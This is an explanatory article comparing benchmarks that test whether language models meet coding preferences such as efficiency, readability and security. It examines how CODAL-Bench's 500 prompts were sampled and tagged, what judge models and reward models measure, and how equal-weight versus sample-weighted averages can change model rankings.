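# Benchmarks for whether language models follow coding preferences: balanced sampling, what is measured, and automated judges

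## What coding preferences are and how they differ from correctness

A coding preference is a quality that someone wants in a program, or in the explanation that comes with it, other than that the program passes its tests. Speed, security and readability are common examples, and so is keeping to the style of an existing project. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write a large share of new code, and researchers compare them with benchmarks: fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. For most coding benchmarks the rule is to run the code and see whether it works. A smaller group of benchmarks scores the other qualities. Among them is CODAL-Bench, which Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2024), in *CodeUltraFeedback*, assembled from 500 programming prompts spread equally over five preferences. (Later versions of the paper use the name CodeUltraFeedback-Bench.)

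### Two programs that pass the same tests

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that takes a string of arithmetic, such as `2+3*4`, and returns the result. One solution is two lines long.

```python
def calculate(expression):
    return eval(expression)
```

Python's `eval` runs any expression it receives. A more careful solution parses the string first and computes only what it recognises as arithmetic.

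```python
import ast, operator

OPS = {ast.Add: operator.add, ast.Sub: operator.sub,
       ast.Mult: operator.mul, ast.Div: operator.truediv}

def calculate(expression):
    def value(node):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Constant) and type(node.value) in (int, float):
            return node.value
        if isinstance(node, ast.BinOp) and type(node.op) in OPS:
            return OPS[type(node.op)](value(node.left), value(node.right))
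        raise ValueError("only numbers and + - * / are allowed")
    return value(ast.parse(expression, mode="eval").body)
```

Suppose two calculator programs both pass tests that check that `2+3*4` gives 14 and `(1+2)/4` gives 0.75. The short one, which uses `eval`, is dangerous on a public website because a visitor can type a command that deletes files and the server will run it, whereas the long one raises an error. But the short program is faster, since the long one works through the expression piece by piece, and a programmer can understand it at a glance, so someone writing a throwaway script for their own use might reasonably choose it. *BaxBench* (2025), a benchmark of 392 tasks in which models write the server side of web applications, includes a similar calculator task, where code that relies on `eval` meets the specification but an attacker can exploit it.

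Code is functionally correct if it does what the task asked, which in practice means that it passes tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) set the pattern with HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with 7.7 tests each on average. Earlier researchers had mostly measured how closely generated code resembled a reference solution, which penalizes correct programs that are written differently. HumanEval's measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions passes all the tests. To estimate it, researchers have the model write more than k solutions, count the ones that pass, and calculate how often a random draw of k would include a passing one. If 3 of 10 solutions pass, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is about 92%. Codex, the OpenAI model introduced in the same paper, scored 28.8% with one sample per problem.

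A pass rate depends on how thorough the tests are. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added tests to HumanEval, and almost every score fell, with pass@1 dropping by up to 19.3%. The border between correctness and preference also depends on the tests. If one of the calculator's tests supplied a malicious string and expected an error, the `eval` version would be incorrect. Test-writers decide how much security a program needs to count as "working", and most have left security out. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, reports that exploits succeeded against around half of the programs that had passed BaxBench's functional tests.

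Tests also barely distinguish the strongest models now. Kadam reports a top score of 97% in September 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, the most cited benchmark of repairs to real software projects. When almost every answer passes, any remaining differences between models must be in qualities the tests don't measure.

### Which preferences the benchmarks choose

There is no agreed list of coding preferences, so each benchmark's designers choose their own. The three benchmarks compared here also work differently. In CODAL-Bench, the model under test writes an answer and a judge model scores it. A judge model is a language model that researchers use to rate or compare responses. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodePrefBench, which has 1,364 preference pairs. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, one of them labelled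 better, and the model under test has to pick the better one. Themis-CodeRewardBench, from *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026), has about 8,900 pairs in eight programming languages and tests reward models. A reward model gives a response a numerical score, and its developers train it on preference pairs to score the better response in each pair higher.

| Quality | CODAL-Bench | CodePrefBench | Themis-CodeRewardBench |
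|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | none | correctness | functional correctness |
| Speed | complexity and efficiency | efficiency | execution efficiency |
| Memory use | part of complexity and efficiency | none | memory efficiency |
| Security | none | security | security |
| Readability | readability | none | readability and maintainability |
| Style | style | none | part of readability and maintainability |
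| Explanation of the code | explanation | none | none |
| Following the user's instructions | instruction following | none | none |
| Programmers' overall choice | none | developer preference | none |

CODAL-Bench is unusual in having no security category. A judge model might still mark the `eval` calculator down for bad style, but none of the five categories requires it to, and the program does well on speed and readability. *NoFunEval* (Singhal, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark of this type, covers latency, resource use, runtime efficiency, maintainability and security. *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (2026) also includes security, along with maintainability, robustness, efficiency and resource usage.

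Two of CODAL-Bench's five categories, explanation and instruction following, are also not properties of the code. Weyssow and colleagues define explanation as the detailed natural-language account that accompanies a solution. Removing that account would sharply lower the explanation score without changing how the program runs. They define instruction following as strict adherence to what the user asked, so it concerns the fit between a request and a response. It overlaps with functional correctness, since a function that sorts in ascending order when the user wanted descending order fails on both counts. A model can therefore raise its CODAL-Bench average by writing better prose around the same programs, which is reasonable to want from a coding assistant but does not make the software better.

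Even where benchmarks use the same labels, the labels may cover different things. CODAL-Bench puts speed and use of resources under one heading, while Themis gives memory its own. Programmers often make code faster by using more memory, for instance by storing results to avoid computing them twice. Such a change would count as an improvement under one Themis heading and a loss under another. In CODAL-Bench, the judge model has to decide whether the added speed justifies the extra memory.

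### Questions with an answer and matters of taste

Some preferences involve questions that anyone can settle with a test. Running two programs on the same inputs and the same machine shows which is faster, and trying a string in a sandbox shows whether it makes the server delete a file. These checks have their own difficulties, covered in the section on scoring with tests and tools, but people who disagree about the result can at least agree on what would resolve it.

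How many comments a program should have depends on who reads it. A student reading their first sorting algorithm may want a note on every line, while an engineer who maintains the same code may find those notes a nuisance because somebody has to update them whenever the code changes. Neither is mistaken. We can compare the speed of two programs given some inputs and a machine, but there is no fact about which is better commented for a benchmark to measure until we specify the reader and what that reader wants.

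Benchmark designers choose which preferences to reward, sometimes without saying so. CodeUltraFeedback, the dataset of 10,000 prompts that CODAL-Bench comes from, uses a judge model whose instructions reserve the top readability mark for code with "comprehensive comments/documentation that make it accessible to all users", as a student might prefer. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, delete the comments before showing a model the code for judgments of correctness, efficiency and security, because they think comments should not affect the outcome.

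Programmers often differ over which solution they prefer, as CodePrefBench's developer-preference category shows. Liu and colleagues had 18 developers compare pairs of solutions to 309 tasks. Three developers judged each pair, choosing the solution they would use or skipping the pair if they saw a tie. The benchmark kept only the 145 pairs, fewer than half, on which their choices did not conflict. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also means that a model's score in this category covers only the easier questions of taste, where developers already agree.

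*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) divides preferences differently, by whether anyone can verify the best solution. It puts efficiency among those where nobody can, together with complexity and conciseness, on the grounds that an undiscovered faster program may always exist. This is correct, and it matters for training, where one would like to know whether the example answer is the best available. It matters less for a benchmark that compares two given programs, because one can check which is faster without knowing the fastest possible program.

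The distinction between checkable questions and matters of taste is not perfectly clean. Checkable questions also need some terms specified, such as the hardware. Kadam cites a study of energy use in which the ranking of human and model-written code changed depending on whether the code ran on a server, a PC or a very small computer called a Raspberry Pi. A matter of taste becomes checkable once someone states it as a specific instruction. For example, "well commented" has no test until it is replaced by something like "a one-line comment above every function", which is easy to check. SWE-IF, a benchmark that *SWE-NFI* (2026) describes, takes this approach by adding instructions about qualities other than correctness to existing programming problems. Kadam counts 30 such instructions, all verifiable.

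### Writing it unasked, writing it when told, and picking it out

A benchmark for a single preference, such as security, can still test quite different abilities, and a model may do well at one and badly at another. The benchmark can give the model the calculator task without mentioning attackers and check whether the code it writes is safe. It can add to the prompt that the code must be safe against malicious input. Or it can show the model both calculators and ask which is safer.

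Testing models without stating a preference is closest to ordinary use, since people seldom spell out everything they want. In *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026) did this by asking models only to fix bugs in real Python projects. They compared an older and a newer model from each of two families, Claude and DeepSeek. They measured the working repairs' processor time and memory use, and checked them with static analysers, programs that look for faults in code without running it. The newer models fixed more bugs: 133 against 108 for Claude, and 133 against 79 for DeepSeek. On the bugs that both models in a family fixed (71 for Claude, 56 for DeepSeek), the newer repairs were not consistently better. Most differences in one analyser's count of security and maintenance warnings were zero. The samples are small, and small repairs leave little room for differences.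 Kadam ran thirteen current models on a wider set of tests and found that maintainability and security rise with a model's general capability, but efficiency does not.

A poor result on a quality the prompt didn't ask for has two possible causes. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) calls it a capability failure when the model could not write the secure version, and a specification failure when it could have but did not infer that security was required. To separate the two, Farinha gave Claude models a list of security requirements selected for each task from Farinha's own manual. On 59 short Python tasks, the share that passed every security test rose from 44% to 78%. On 28 BaxBench scenarios, the share of working programs that resisted every attack rose from 65% to 86%, about the level the model reached when the prompt named the weaknesses being tested.

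So a good part of the failure came from an incomplete specification. The second result needs careful interpretation, however, because only 21 programs worked, down from 26, and the number that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18. Of the six programs that newly failed, four had become stricter than the tests allowed, so they failed over a preference that the task did not mention. One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test logged in with `pass1`.

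Telling a model what you want does not always help. In Kadam's own experiments, a general request for quality code increased the number of faults that static analysers reported and left judge models' ratings almost unchanged. Kadam also describes results from RACE, a benchmark that states its requirements in the prompt. When given five requirements at once, almost all models scored close to zero on writing correct code that met all five. Benchmarks such as RACE and NoFunEval measure how well a model follows instructions about quality, but they do not show what it writes by default.

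In 2024, Singhal and colleagues tested 27 models on the same items in two ways. Each model had to edit a program to meet a stated requirement, and separately had to choose between the original and an improved version. Choosing might seem easier, but the models did surprisingly badly at it, even on plain bugs that they could often repair. This was partly because a model had to choose correctly with the two programs in both orders, which random guessing achieves only a quarter of the time. Still, models of that period could clearly produce improvements that they could not reliably recognise.

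More recent reward models recognise correct code well but are worse at judging other qualities. Athene-RM-70B, one of the strongest existing models that Paul and colleagues tested, chose the correct program in 88% of pairs about correctness but the faster one in only 67% of pairs about speed, where guessing would give 50%. Their own 32-billion-parameter model, trained on pairs covering all five of their criteria, reached 94% on correctness and 85% on speed. Weakness at judging speed also matters for CODAL-Bench, where a judge model gives the marks, because a judge that cannot tell fast code from slow cannot grade the efficiency of another model's code.

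## How CODAL-Bench chooses its 500 prompts

CODAL-Bench is a small part of CodeUltraFeedback, a dataset that Weyssow and colleagues built mainly for training. They first posted it in 2024, and a revised account appeared in *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* (Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues, 2026). Nobody picked the 500 prompts individually, so the meaning of a score depends on where the larger dataset's instructions came from and how each was assigned a preference.

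### Where the instructions come from

Language models wrote the instructions, in two stages. The starting point was CodeAlpaca, a set of about 20,000 tasks that its makers obtained by prompting language models. *TRACER*, a framework for detecting test material in training data, describes them as mostly single-function Python problems (*TRACER* (2026) also covers several related datasets). The second stage made such tasks harder by a method known as Evol-Instruct, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WizardCoder*, adapted to code. They gave GPT-3.5 a task, told it to raise the difficulty "a bit", and suggested one of five ways to do so:

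- add a new constraint, in about ten words
- replace a common requirement with a rarer, more specific one
- require more steps of reasoning
- supply a piece of faulty code as a misleading reference
- demand more in time or memory use, though only now and then

They then put the harder tasks through further rounds. *Magicoder* (2023), which introduced a family of coding models, used about 110,000 tasks that GPT-4 generated in an open reproduction of this method. Its developers removed 89 tasks that matched items in well-known benchmarks. Every instruction in CodeUltraFeedback comes from the resulting set, Magicoder Evol-Instruct.

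One example instruction from Weyssow and colleagues asks for a Python program that performs a ternary search and illustrates "the functionality of each critical stage in the searching process". Ternary search finds an item in a sorted list by checking two points that divide the list into thirds, then keeping only the third that could contain the item. Programmers rarely need it because the more familiar binary search, which halves the list each time, usually takes fewer checks. The task may well have started as a request for binary search that a model changed to something less common.

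### From 10,000 instructions to 500

Weyssow and colleagues drew 10,000 instructions at random, a number they chose to limit their OpenAI bill. They assigned 2,000 to each of their five preferences, so each instruction has one preference tag.

For each instruction, they then picked four models at random from a pool of 14. The pool ranged from GPT-4-Turbo to small open models such as Mistral-7B-Instruct, all available by early 2024 and long since overtaken by newer models. Each model received the instruction and a "principle", a sentence or two telling it to follow the tagged preference. ChatGPT wrote ten principles for each preference.

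The ten principles were meant to produce varied answers, but they are close paraphrases of each other. For example, all the readability principles call for clear comments and documentation, and nine of them call for brief comments. Most of the variety in the answers must have come from the models.

GPT-3.5-Turbo then judged the answers. It received all four answers to an instruction at once, with the grading criteria for the tagged preference, and gave each a mark from 1 to 5 and a short rationale. Weyssow and colleagues chose this method because they expected it to be more consistent than marking each answer alone. The average marks ranged from 2.62 for WizardLM-7B to 3.98 for GPT-4-Turbo.

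CODAL-Bench consists of 500 instructions drawn at random from the 10,000, with 100 for each preference. The other 9,500 became training data. In the benchmark, a judge model scores each new answer from 1 to 10 against a reference answer. The marks from 1 to 5 are used only in the training data. Each instruction keeps its tag, which determines what the judge evaluates.

### One answer under five tags

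Weyssow and colleagues tagged the ternary-search instruction "readability", even though it asks for an explanation of each stage. Suppose a model answers with the function below, followed by several paragraphs explaining the search step by step.

```python
def ternary_search(items, target):
    low, high = 0, len(items) - 1
    while low <= high:
        third = (high - low) // 3
        left, right = low + third, high - third
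        if items[left] == target:
            return left
        if items[right] == target:
            return right
        if target < items[left]:
            high = left - 1
        elif target > items[right]:
            low = right + 1
        else:
            low, high = left + 1, right - 1
    return -1
```

The table paraphrases the criteria for each tag and gives the mark this answer would probably earn.

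| Tag | What the judge has to assess | Probable mark |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Does the answer do exactly what the user asked, and was any departure necessary or requested? | High: it is a ternary search, with every stage explained |
| Explanation | Is there a clear and thorough account of the code's logic, structure and design choices, which a broad audience can follow? | High: the prose provides one |
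| Complexity and efficiency | Does the code save time, memory and processor use, with accurate and well-chosen algorithms? | Hard to predict |
| Readability | Are the code and comments clear? Are the comments short but informative, and do they help explain the code? Could people of varied technical backgrounds follow it? | Low: there are no comments |
| Style | Is the code easy to read and change, efficient, and written the way experienced users of the language would write it? | Fairly high |

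So the same answer could score near the top as an explanation and near the bottom for readability, although a generous judge might count the prose as documentation.

 

Comments seem to weigh heavily in the marks GPT-3.5 gave to real answers. It gave CodeLlama-13B-Instruct a 2 on this instruction, describing the code as clear but the comments as minimal. It gave GPT-4's answer a 5, partly because the comments compared ternary search with binary search, which the instruction, as Weyssow and colleagues print it, does not request. The principles also conflict somewhat with the criteria, since most of the readability principles call for brief comments but the top mark is for comprehensive ones.

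Efficiency is hard to predict because the user has asked for a slower method. In a sorted list of a million items, a ternary search may check about 26 of them, while a binary search needs at most 20. A model could make the program faster by switching to binary search, but that would ignore the request. Under the criteria, the judge has to decide whether to penalise an algorithm the user demanded.

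The tags also overlap. The criteria for style include efficiency and readability, so a model that learns to write faster code could score higher on both efficiency and style.

### Whether the model is following a preference

CodeUltraFeedback takes its name and much of its method from *UltraFeedback*, a general dataset by Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), but the two handle preferences differently. Cui and colleagues chose instructions to suit the qualities they cared about, including two sets of questions designed to test truthfulness. They also had GPT-4 rate every answer on all four qualities, so they didn't need tags to determine which quality to rate. Weyssow and colleagues obtained one rating per answer, or 40,000 in total, where rating all five preferences would have taken 200,000. As a result, the ratings cannot show whether the answers with the fullest comments also tend to be the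 slowest.

Weyssow and colleagues don't describe a rule for matching tags to instructions, and they most likely assigned the tags without regard to content. They report a random draw and an even split, and sorting a random draw by content would be unlikely to produce five groups of exactly 2,000. The ternary-search instruction is further evidence, since it fits "explanation" better than "readability".

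If the tags are random, each preference gets the same mix of tasks apart from chance, so if a model scores lower on efficiency than on readability, harder tasks in the efficiency group are unlikely to be the reason. But some tasks will leave little room to improve the quality named in their tag. For example, a program that prints a greeting can hardly be made more efficient. Other tasks will state a preference that their tag doesn't cover. An instruction with a strict limit on running time could end up under "explanation", where none of the criteria concern speed.

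It also matters whether the model under test knows which preference its answer will be judged on. The 14 models that wrote the training answers knew, because each was given a principle. Weyssow and colleagues do not state whether they also add a principle to the CODAL-Bench prompts. The judge's prompt contains the instruction, the criteria, the reference and the answer, which is consistent with either procedure. In a footnote, they say they chose the term "coding preferences" to capture "the process of instructing LLMs with explicit preferences", but this describes the project as a whole.

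If the prompt does include a principle, the benchmark measures how well a model responds to a general request for readable or efficient code. This can fairly be called following a preference, although the request is vague, and Kadam's experiments found little benefit from general requests for quality.

If the prompt omits the principle, the benchmark measures a model's habits. A model that explains ternary search in prose may get a low mark because it wasn't told that the judge would look for comments. The mark is still useful, but it shows only that the model's habits differ from the criteria, not that it failed to follow a preference. The exception is the instruction-following category, where the user's request is itself the preference, so the prompt always includes it.

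No user expressed the preference in either case. The researchers chose the five preferences and attached them to the instructions, although the abstract of the 2026 version refers to "user-defined coding preferences". Anyone who reruns the benchmark should report whether the prompts included a principle, since two teams that handled this differently could get different scores for the same model.

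### What a random draw lets through

Weyssow and colleagues selected the prompts at random, and say that future versions should filter them more rigorously, possibly with human annotators. Their revised paper keeps this caveat. Without a filter, any unclear or impossible instructions in the sample stay there. Evol-Instruct could easily produce some, since it repeatedly adds requirements and sometimes adds faulty code on purpose. Every model they tested on CODAL-Bench scored lowest on instruction following, and they suggest vague instructions as one possible reason.

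Machine-written exercises also differ from the requests programmers make at work. Luo and colleagues call each task a "programming test question" in their rewriting prompt, and the ternary-search instruction reads like one. A model could do well on such questions and still write code that colleagues would struggle to fit into an existing project, because the questions don't involve one.

Another problem is that the prompts were public before the benchmark existed. *Magicoder* trained the S versions of its models on the same set of about 110,000 tasks, so their training data included the prompts that later became CODAL-Bench, along with answers by GPT-4. The same is true of any other model trained on the full set. Weyssow and colleagues avoided this in their own supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) by first removing all 10,000 CodeUltraFeedback instructions from the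 set.

Every prompt is also a single request with a single answer. In practice, programmers often look at the first version and ask for changes, which gives the model another attempt and much more information about what they want.

Adding security as a sixth preference would require prompts that suit it. The researchers could write security criteria and ten principles and use random tags to assign them to another 2,000 instructions. But many short exercises, such as a ternary search of a list in memory, give an attacker almost nothing to exploit, so a judge would have little to assess. BaxBench can test security because it asks for web applications, which attackers can send input to.

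### Prompts from programmers' questions and complaints

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Aligning CodeLLMs on Human Preference*, put far more human work into choosing prompts. Their benchmark, CodeArena, has 397 prompts in 40 categories and 44 programming languages. They collected programming questions and other code-related text from websites, used a language model to sort the material into categories, and sampled 2,000 items evenly across the categories. Four annotators chose 822 suitable items and wrote a new question based on each. Four senior developers then voted on whether each question was valid and solvable, and the benchmark kept only questions that at least three of them approved.

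The prompts are therefore adaptations of real questions, and many are more practical than a ternary search. One asks for JavaScript that copies the text between a given starting word and ending word. The filtering undid the even sampling, however. The 40 categories fall into seven broad classes, the largest of which has 131 prompts and the smallest 7. A random draw from a large pool can give every group the same number of prompts, but reviewers will then reject more from some groups than from others, so the numbers become uneven unless the reviewers replace what they reject.

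CodeArena's categories are subjects, such as databases or interface design, while CODAL-Bench's are qualities of an answer. CodeArena's judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4-Turbo and picks the better one overall. Judging answers overall avoids mismatched tags, but readers can't tell from a low score whether the code was slow, badly explained or wrong.

*CodeAlignBench* (Mehralian, Shar and colleagues, 2025) bases its instructions on what programmers dislike in code. The researchers showed 30 developers, ten each for Python, Java and JavaScript, pairs of programs that both passed their tests. The developers either chose the program they preferred and wrote an instruction that would improve the other, or said they had no preference. The researchers excluded developers whose choices changed when they saw the same pair again. They then removed instructions that were ambiguous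 or too specific, which left a catalogue of 228. It includes requests to add comments and requests to remove unnecessary ones, so the benchmark does not depend on one view of how many comments good code should have.

The benchmark samples evenly from the types of instruction, much as CODAL-Bench does with its preferences, but it also uses a program to check that each instruction applies to the code. For example, it pairs "Avoid recursion" only with solutions in which a function calls itself. The model under test always sees the instruction, so a score measures whether the model followed a stated preference.

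Mehralian and colleagues tested the instructions both with the original problem and as follow-ups to code already written. The ten models they tested, from 2025 and earlier, did better with follow-ups. GPT-5 followed 74% of the Python instructions when they came with the problem and 90% when they came afterwards. The earlier code may have helped by showing what needed to change, or one instruction may be easier to handle than a problem and an instruction together. Either way, a benchmark made only of single requests, like CODAL-Bench, will probably understate how well a model can meet a programmer's preferences over a conversation. CodeAlignBench's tasks are artificial too, though, because they pair developers' preferences with problems from programming-contest websites.

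## What equal numbers per preference do to the scores

A benchmark that covers several preferences usually reports one overall score, commonly either the average over all prompts or the average of the scores for each preference. The two are equal on CODAL-Bench because it has 100 prompts per preference. On a benchmark with uneven numbers, the choice between them can change which of two models scores higher.

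### Two ways to average

The equal-weight average is the mean of the per-preference scores. The sample-weighted average is the mean over all items, so a preference with more items counts for more. For a benchmark with K preferences and N items in total, let m1 be a model's mean score on the first preference and n1 the number of items in it, and so on up to mK and nK.

```
equal-weight average    = (m1 + m2 + ... + mK) / K
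sample-weighted average = (n1*m1 + n2*m2 + ... + nK*mK) / N
```

The first formula weights every preference by 1/K, while the second weights the first preference by n1/N. If all preferences have the same number of items, n, then N is K times n, so n/N equals 1/K and the two formulas agree. In CODAL-Bench, each preference has 100 of the 500 items, so its weight is one fifth under either formula.

Machine learning researchers often call these the macro-average and the micro-average. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, gives an example with 100 items in three classes. A model labels 80 items correctly, so the sample-weighted score is 80%. The equal-weight average of the three classes is only 74.4%, because the model correctly labels just half the members of one small class. In general, the sample-weighted average is the higher of the two when a model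 does best on the categories with the most items.

### How many prompts a preference needs

A model's score depends partly on which prompts were drawn, and luck matters more when there are fewer prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that the marks within a preference have a standard deviation of 2 on CODAL-Bench's ten-point scale. The 95% margin of error on the mean of n marks is then 1.96 × 2/√n, or ±0.39 for a single preference with 100 prompts and ±0.18 for all 500. Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many prompts.

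Differences between models are less certain than the scores themselves. If two models' errors are independent, the margin on their difference is about ±0.55 for one preference. The margin is probably somewhat smaller in practice, because both models answer the same prompts and some prompts are hard for all models. Still, many differences on a single preference are too small to interpret. Weyssow and colleagues (2024), with GPT-3.5 as the judge, scored WizardCoder-33B at 6.93 for efficiency and CodeLlama-34B-Instruct at 6.42, a difference of 0.51, which is within the margin. Supervised fine-tuning raised the overall average of a smaller model, CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, from 6.00 to 6.51, but when they tested each preference separately, only readability improved significantly.

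An uneven benchmark of the same size would make this worse for most of its preferences. The table compares CODAL-Bench's design with an invented one that has 400 prompts for one preference and 25 for each of the other four, assuming the same standard deviation for both.

| 95% margin of error | 100 prompts for each of five | 400 for one, 25 for each of four |
|---|---|---|
| Largest preference | ±0.39 | ±0.20 |
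| Each of the other four | ±0.39 | ±0.78 |
| Sample-weighted average | ±0.18 | ±0.18 |
| Equal-weight average | ±0.18 | ±0.32 |

With 25 prompts, a model whose true score is 6 could easily score 5.3 or 6.7. This problem doesn't show in the sample-weighted average, which is as precise as before but now mostly measures one preference. The equal-weight average gives four noisy scores a combined weight of 80%.

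For a fixed number of prompts, an even split gives the most precise equal-weight average if scores vary about equally within each preference. A preference whose scores vary more should get more prompts. These margins of error don't account for the judge model's mistakes, and adding prompts would not correct a judge that always overrates long answers.

### A benchmark with mostly correctness pairs

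Themis-CodeRewardBench, which Paul and colleagues released in May 2026, has different numbers of program pairs for different preferences. A reward model's score is the share of all 8,866 pairs in which it rates the better program higher.

| Quality | Pairs | Share of benchmark | Pairs from code commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | 4,778 | 54% | 825 |
| Speed | 1,309 | 15% | 238 |
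| Memory use | 289 | 3% | 252 |
| Readability and maintainability | 1,499 | 17% | 1,371 |
| Security | 991 | 11% | 769 |

Paul and colleagues began with test sets that other researchers had published. These include programs with deliberately inserted bugs, fast and slow solutions to the same contest problem, and vulnerable code with its repair. The largest, RunBugRun, has 2,430 pairs of faulty and corrected contest programs, more than eight times as many as the whole memory category. Existing sets had little on qualities other than correctness, especially outside the most popular programming languages. To fill the gaps, Paul and colleagues mined commits, the recorded changes in a project's history. Their procedure had five steps:

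1. Search public GitHub archives for commits that change a single file in an openly licensed project.
2. Find examples for each quality with search terms such as "memory leak" or "speed up", then train a classifier on them to find more.
3. Keep only changes from June 2019 to January 2021 that a reasonably active project merged and did not later undo. (The project needed at least 15 stars, five contributors and ten reported issues.)
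4. Ask several language models whether each change has one clear purpose, and drop those that don't.
5. Have a language model write a programming request that either version of the file could answer.

The version after the change counts as the better one. This yields pairs that people wrote for real projects, with some evidence that other programmers approved of the change. The evidence that the change worked is weaker, because the procedure doesn't time the programs or measure their memory use. A commit described as a speed-up could be included even if it made the program no faster, as long as the language models judged it to be one.

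The shares in the table therefore largely reflect what data was available. Researchers have built many sets of buggy and fixed programs because tests make them easy to check. The same mining procedure yielded 1,371 usable readability changes but only 252 for memory. Commits that save memory may be rarer or harder to recognise, so this difference doesn't show that programmers care five times as much about readability.

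### A ranking that depends on the weights

Athene-RM-70B's weakness outside correctness is common among the 45 existing reward models that Paul and colleagues tested. Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward scored 89% on correctness, the highest of the 45, but only 61% on speed and 66% on readability. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, built to judge mathematics, scored 80% on correctness and between 55% and 57% on everything else, which is little better than guessing.

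Some models did much worse than guessing. LMUnit, which has 72 billion parameters, scored 7% on memory. It writes its verdict as text, and Paul and colleagues attribute this result to the coarse scores that such models produce. Presumably LMUnit often gave both programs the same score, which counts as a failure.

The averages that Paul and colleagues publish are sample-weighted. They do not state this, but weighting each model's five scores by the number of pairs reproduces the published averages in the table below to within 0.01. They also do not report the figures in the last column, which are calculated from the same five scores.

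| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security | Published average | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-72B-RM | 84.8 | 61.7 | 53.3 | 59.2 | 56.2 | 72.8 | 63.0 |
| UltraRM-13B | 74.2 | 55.2 | 66.4 | 71.2 | 72.5 | 70.4 | 67.9 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7 | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 | 81.2 | 77.1 |
| Themis-RM-0.6B | 77.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 79.3 | 82.1 |

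AceMath-72B-RM, another mathematics model, beats UltraRM-13B by 2.4 points in the published average and loses by 4.8 when the five qualities count equally. Sampling error is unlikely to explain either result, because the margin of error on the difference is about ±1.3 points for the first average and ±2.1 for the second, assuming the two models' errors are independent. The ranking depends on the weights because AceMath is better at correctness and speed, while UltraRM is better at the other three qualities. AceMath wins when correctness has more than about 45% of the weight and the other four qualities share the rest equally.

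Themis-RM-0.6B, the smallest model that Paul and colleagues trained themselves, also swaps ranks with Athene-RM-70B, which is more than a hundred times its size. Athene is better only at correctness. The comparison somewhat favors the small model, because it was trained on commits gathered by the same procedure, though from different projects.

The correctness score also depends on how its sources are weighted. RunBugRun makes up about half of the category, and AceMath scores 86% on it to UltraRM's 68%. But on the 825 bug fixes from commits, UltraRM leads by 73% to 58%. So a team choosing a reward model to spot bugs in ordinary projects might be better off with UltraRM, even though AceMath leads the category by more than ten points. The readability category also combines two sets. Themis-RM-32B, the best model overall, is right on 90% of the commit pairs but only 59% of the 128 pairs from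 NoFunEval. Its category score of 88% mostly reflects the commit pairs, which are the larger set.

Reversals like these don't always happen. Themis-RM-32B comes first overall under both averages, and so does Athene-RM-70B among the 45 existing models. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark of 40 genomic models, has 100 tasks in 13 categories, one of which holds 30 tasks. Its two averages rank the models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.988, where 1 would mean identical orders. In *TasteBench* (2026), which tests predictions about the flavour and texture of foods, the best model also stayed first, but the lower ranks changed more, and the correlation was 0.881. *Why only Micro-F1?* (2022), which compares systems that label the relationship between two things named in a sentence, did find a reversal. One system was significantly better than another under every weighting tested except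 equal weighting, where it did worse.

Changing the weights can change which model ranks first only if the models have different strengths, because a model that is better on every preference ranks first under any weights. CodeUltraFeedback is close to having one model ahead on everything and another behind on everything. In the GPT-3.5 ratings that Weyssow and colleagues report for its 14 models, on all five preferences GPT-4-Turbo has the highest average and WizardLM-7B the lowest, so they would rank first and last under any weights.

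That may be because a good model tends to be good at everything, or because the judge formed a general impression of each answer and let it influence every score. The averages alone can't show which explanation is right, but if it is the second, the five scores contain much less information than they appear to.

### Should every preference count equally?

The main argument for balance is that it protects qualities that are rare in the data but important in use. On Themis-CodeRewardBench, a ten-point improvement on memory raises the published average by a third of a point, while the same improvement on correctness raises it by more than five. Developers trying to climb the ranking would have almost no reason to work on memory. With equal weights, either improvement would raise the average by two points.

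Balance also gives each preference a usable sample, which helps even readers who ignore the overall average. Someone who cares only about readability can use CODAL-Bench's 100 readability prompts and get a margin of error no larger than for any other preference.

But there is no particular reason why the five preferences should be equally important. A security hole that exposes a company's customer data does more harm than a missing comment that delays a colleague by a few minutes. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), an OECD guide to indexes that rank countries, calls weights "essentially value judgements". It notes that equal weighting is also a choice of weights, and that it can disguise the lack of any basis for choosing. CODAL-Bench seems open to this criticism. Weyssow and colleagues justify the even split as "a balanced representation of each preference", which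 explains why no preference is neglected but not why explanation should count as much as efficiency.

With equal weights, how much a quality counts also depends on how the designers drew up the list of preferences. Themis-CodeRewardBench lists speed and memory separately, so together they make up 40% of the score, compared with 20% on CODAL-Bench. Efficiency therefore counts twice as much on Themis-CodeRewardBench, even if nobody decided that it should. Security makes up 20% of the score on Themis-CodeRewardBench and isn't included in CODAL-Bench.

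The sample-weighted average is well justified when the items are a random sample of real requests, because it then estimates how well the model will do on the next request, which is what many users want to know. Neither benchmark discussed here is such a sample. The pairs in Themis-CodeRewardBench reflect which datasets existed, and the tags in CODAL-Bench were split evenly by design. Sample weights and equal weights are both somewhat arbitrary here, but equal weights seem the better default because they are easy to state and don't change when somebody publishes another large collection of buggy programs.

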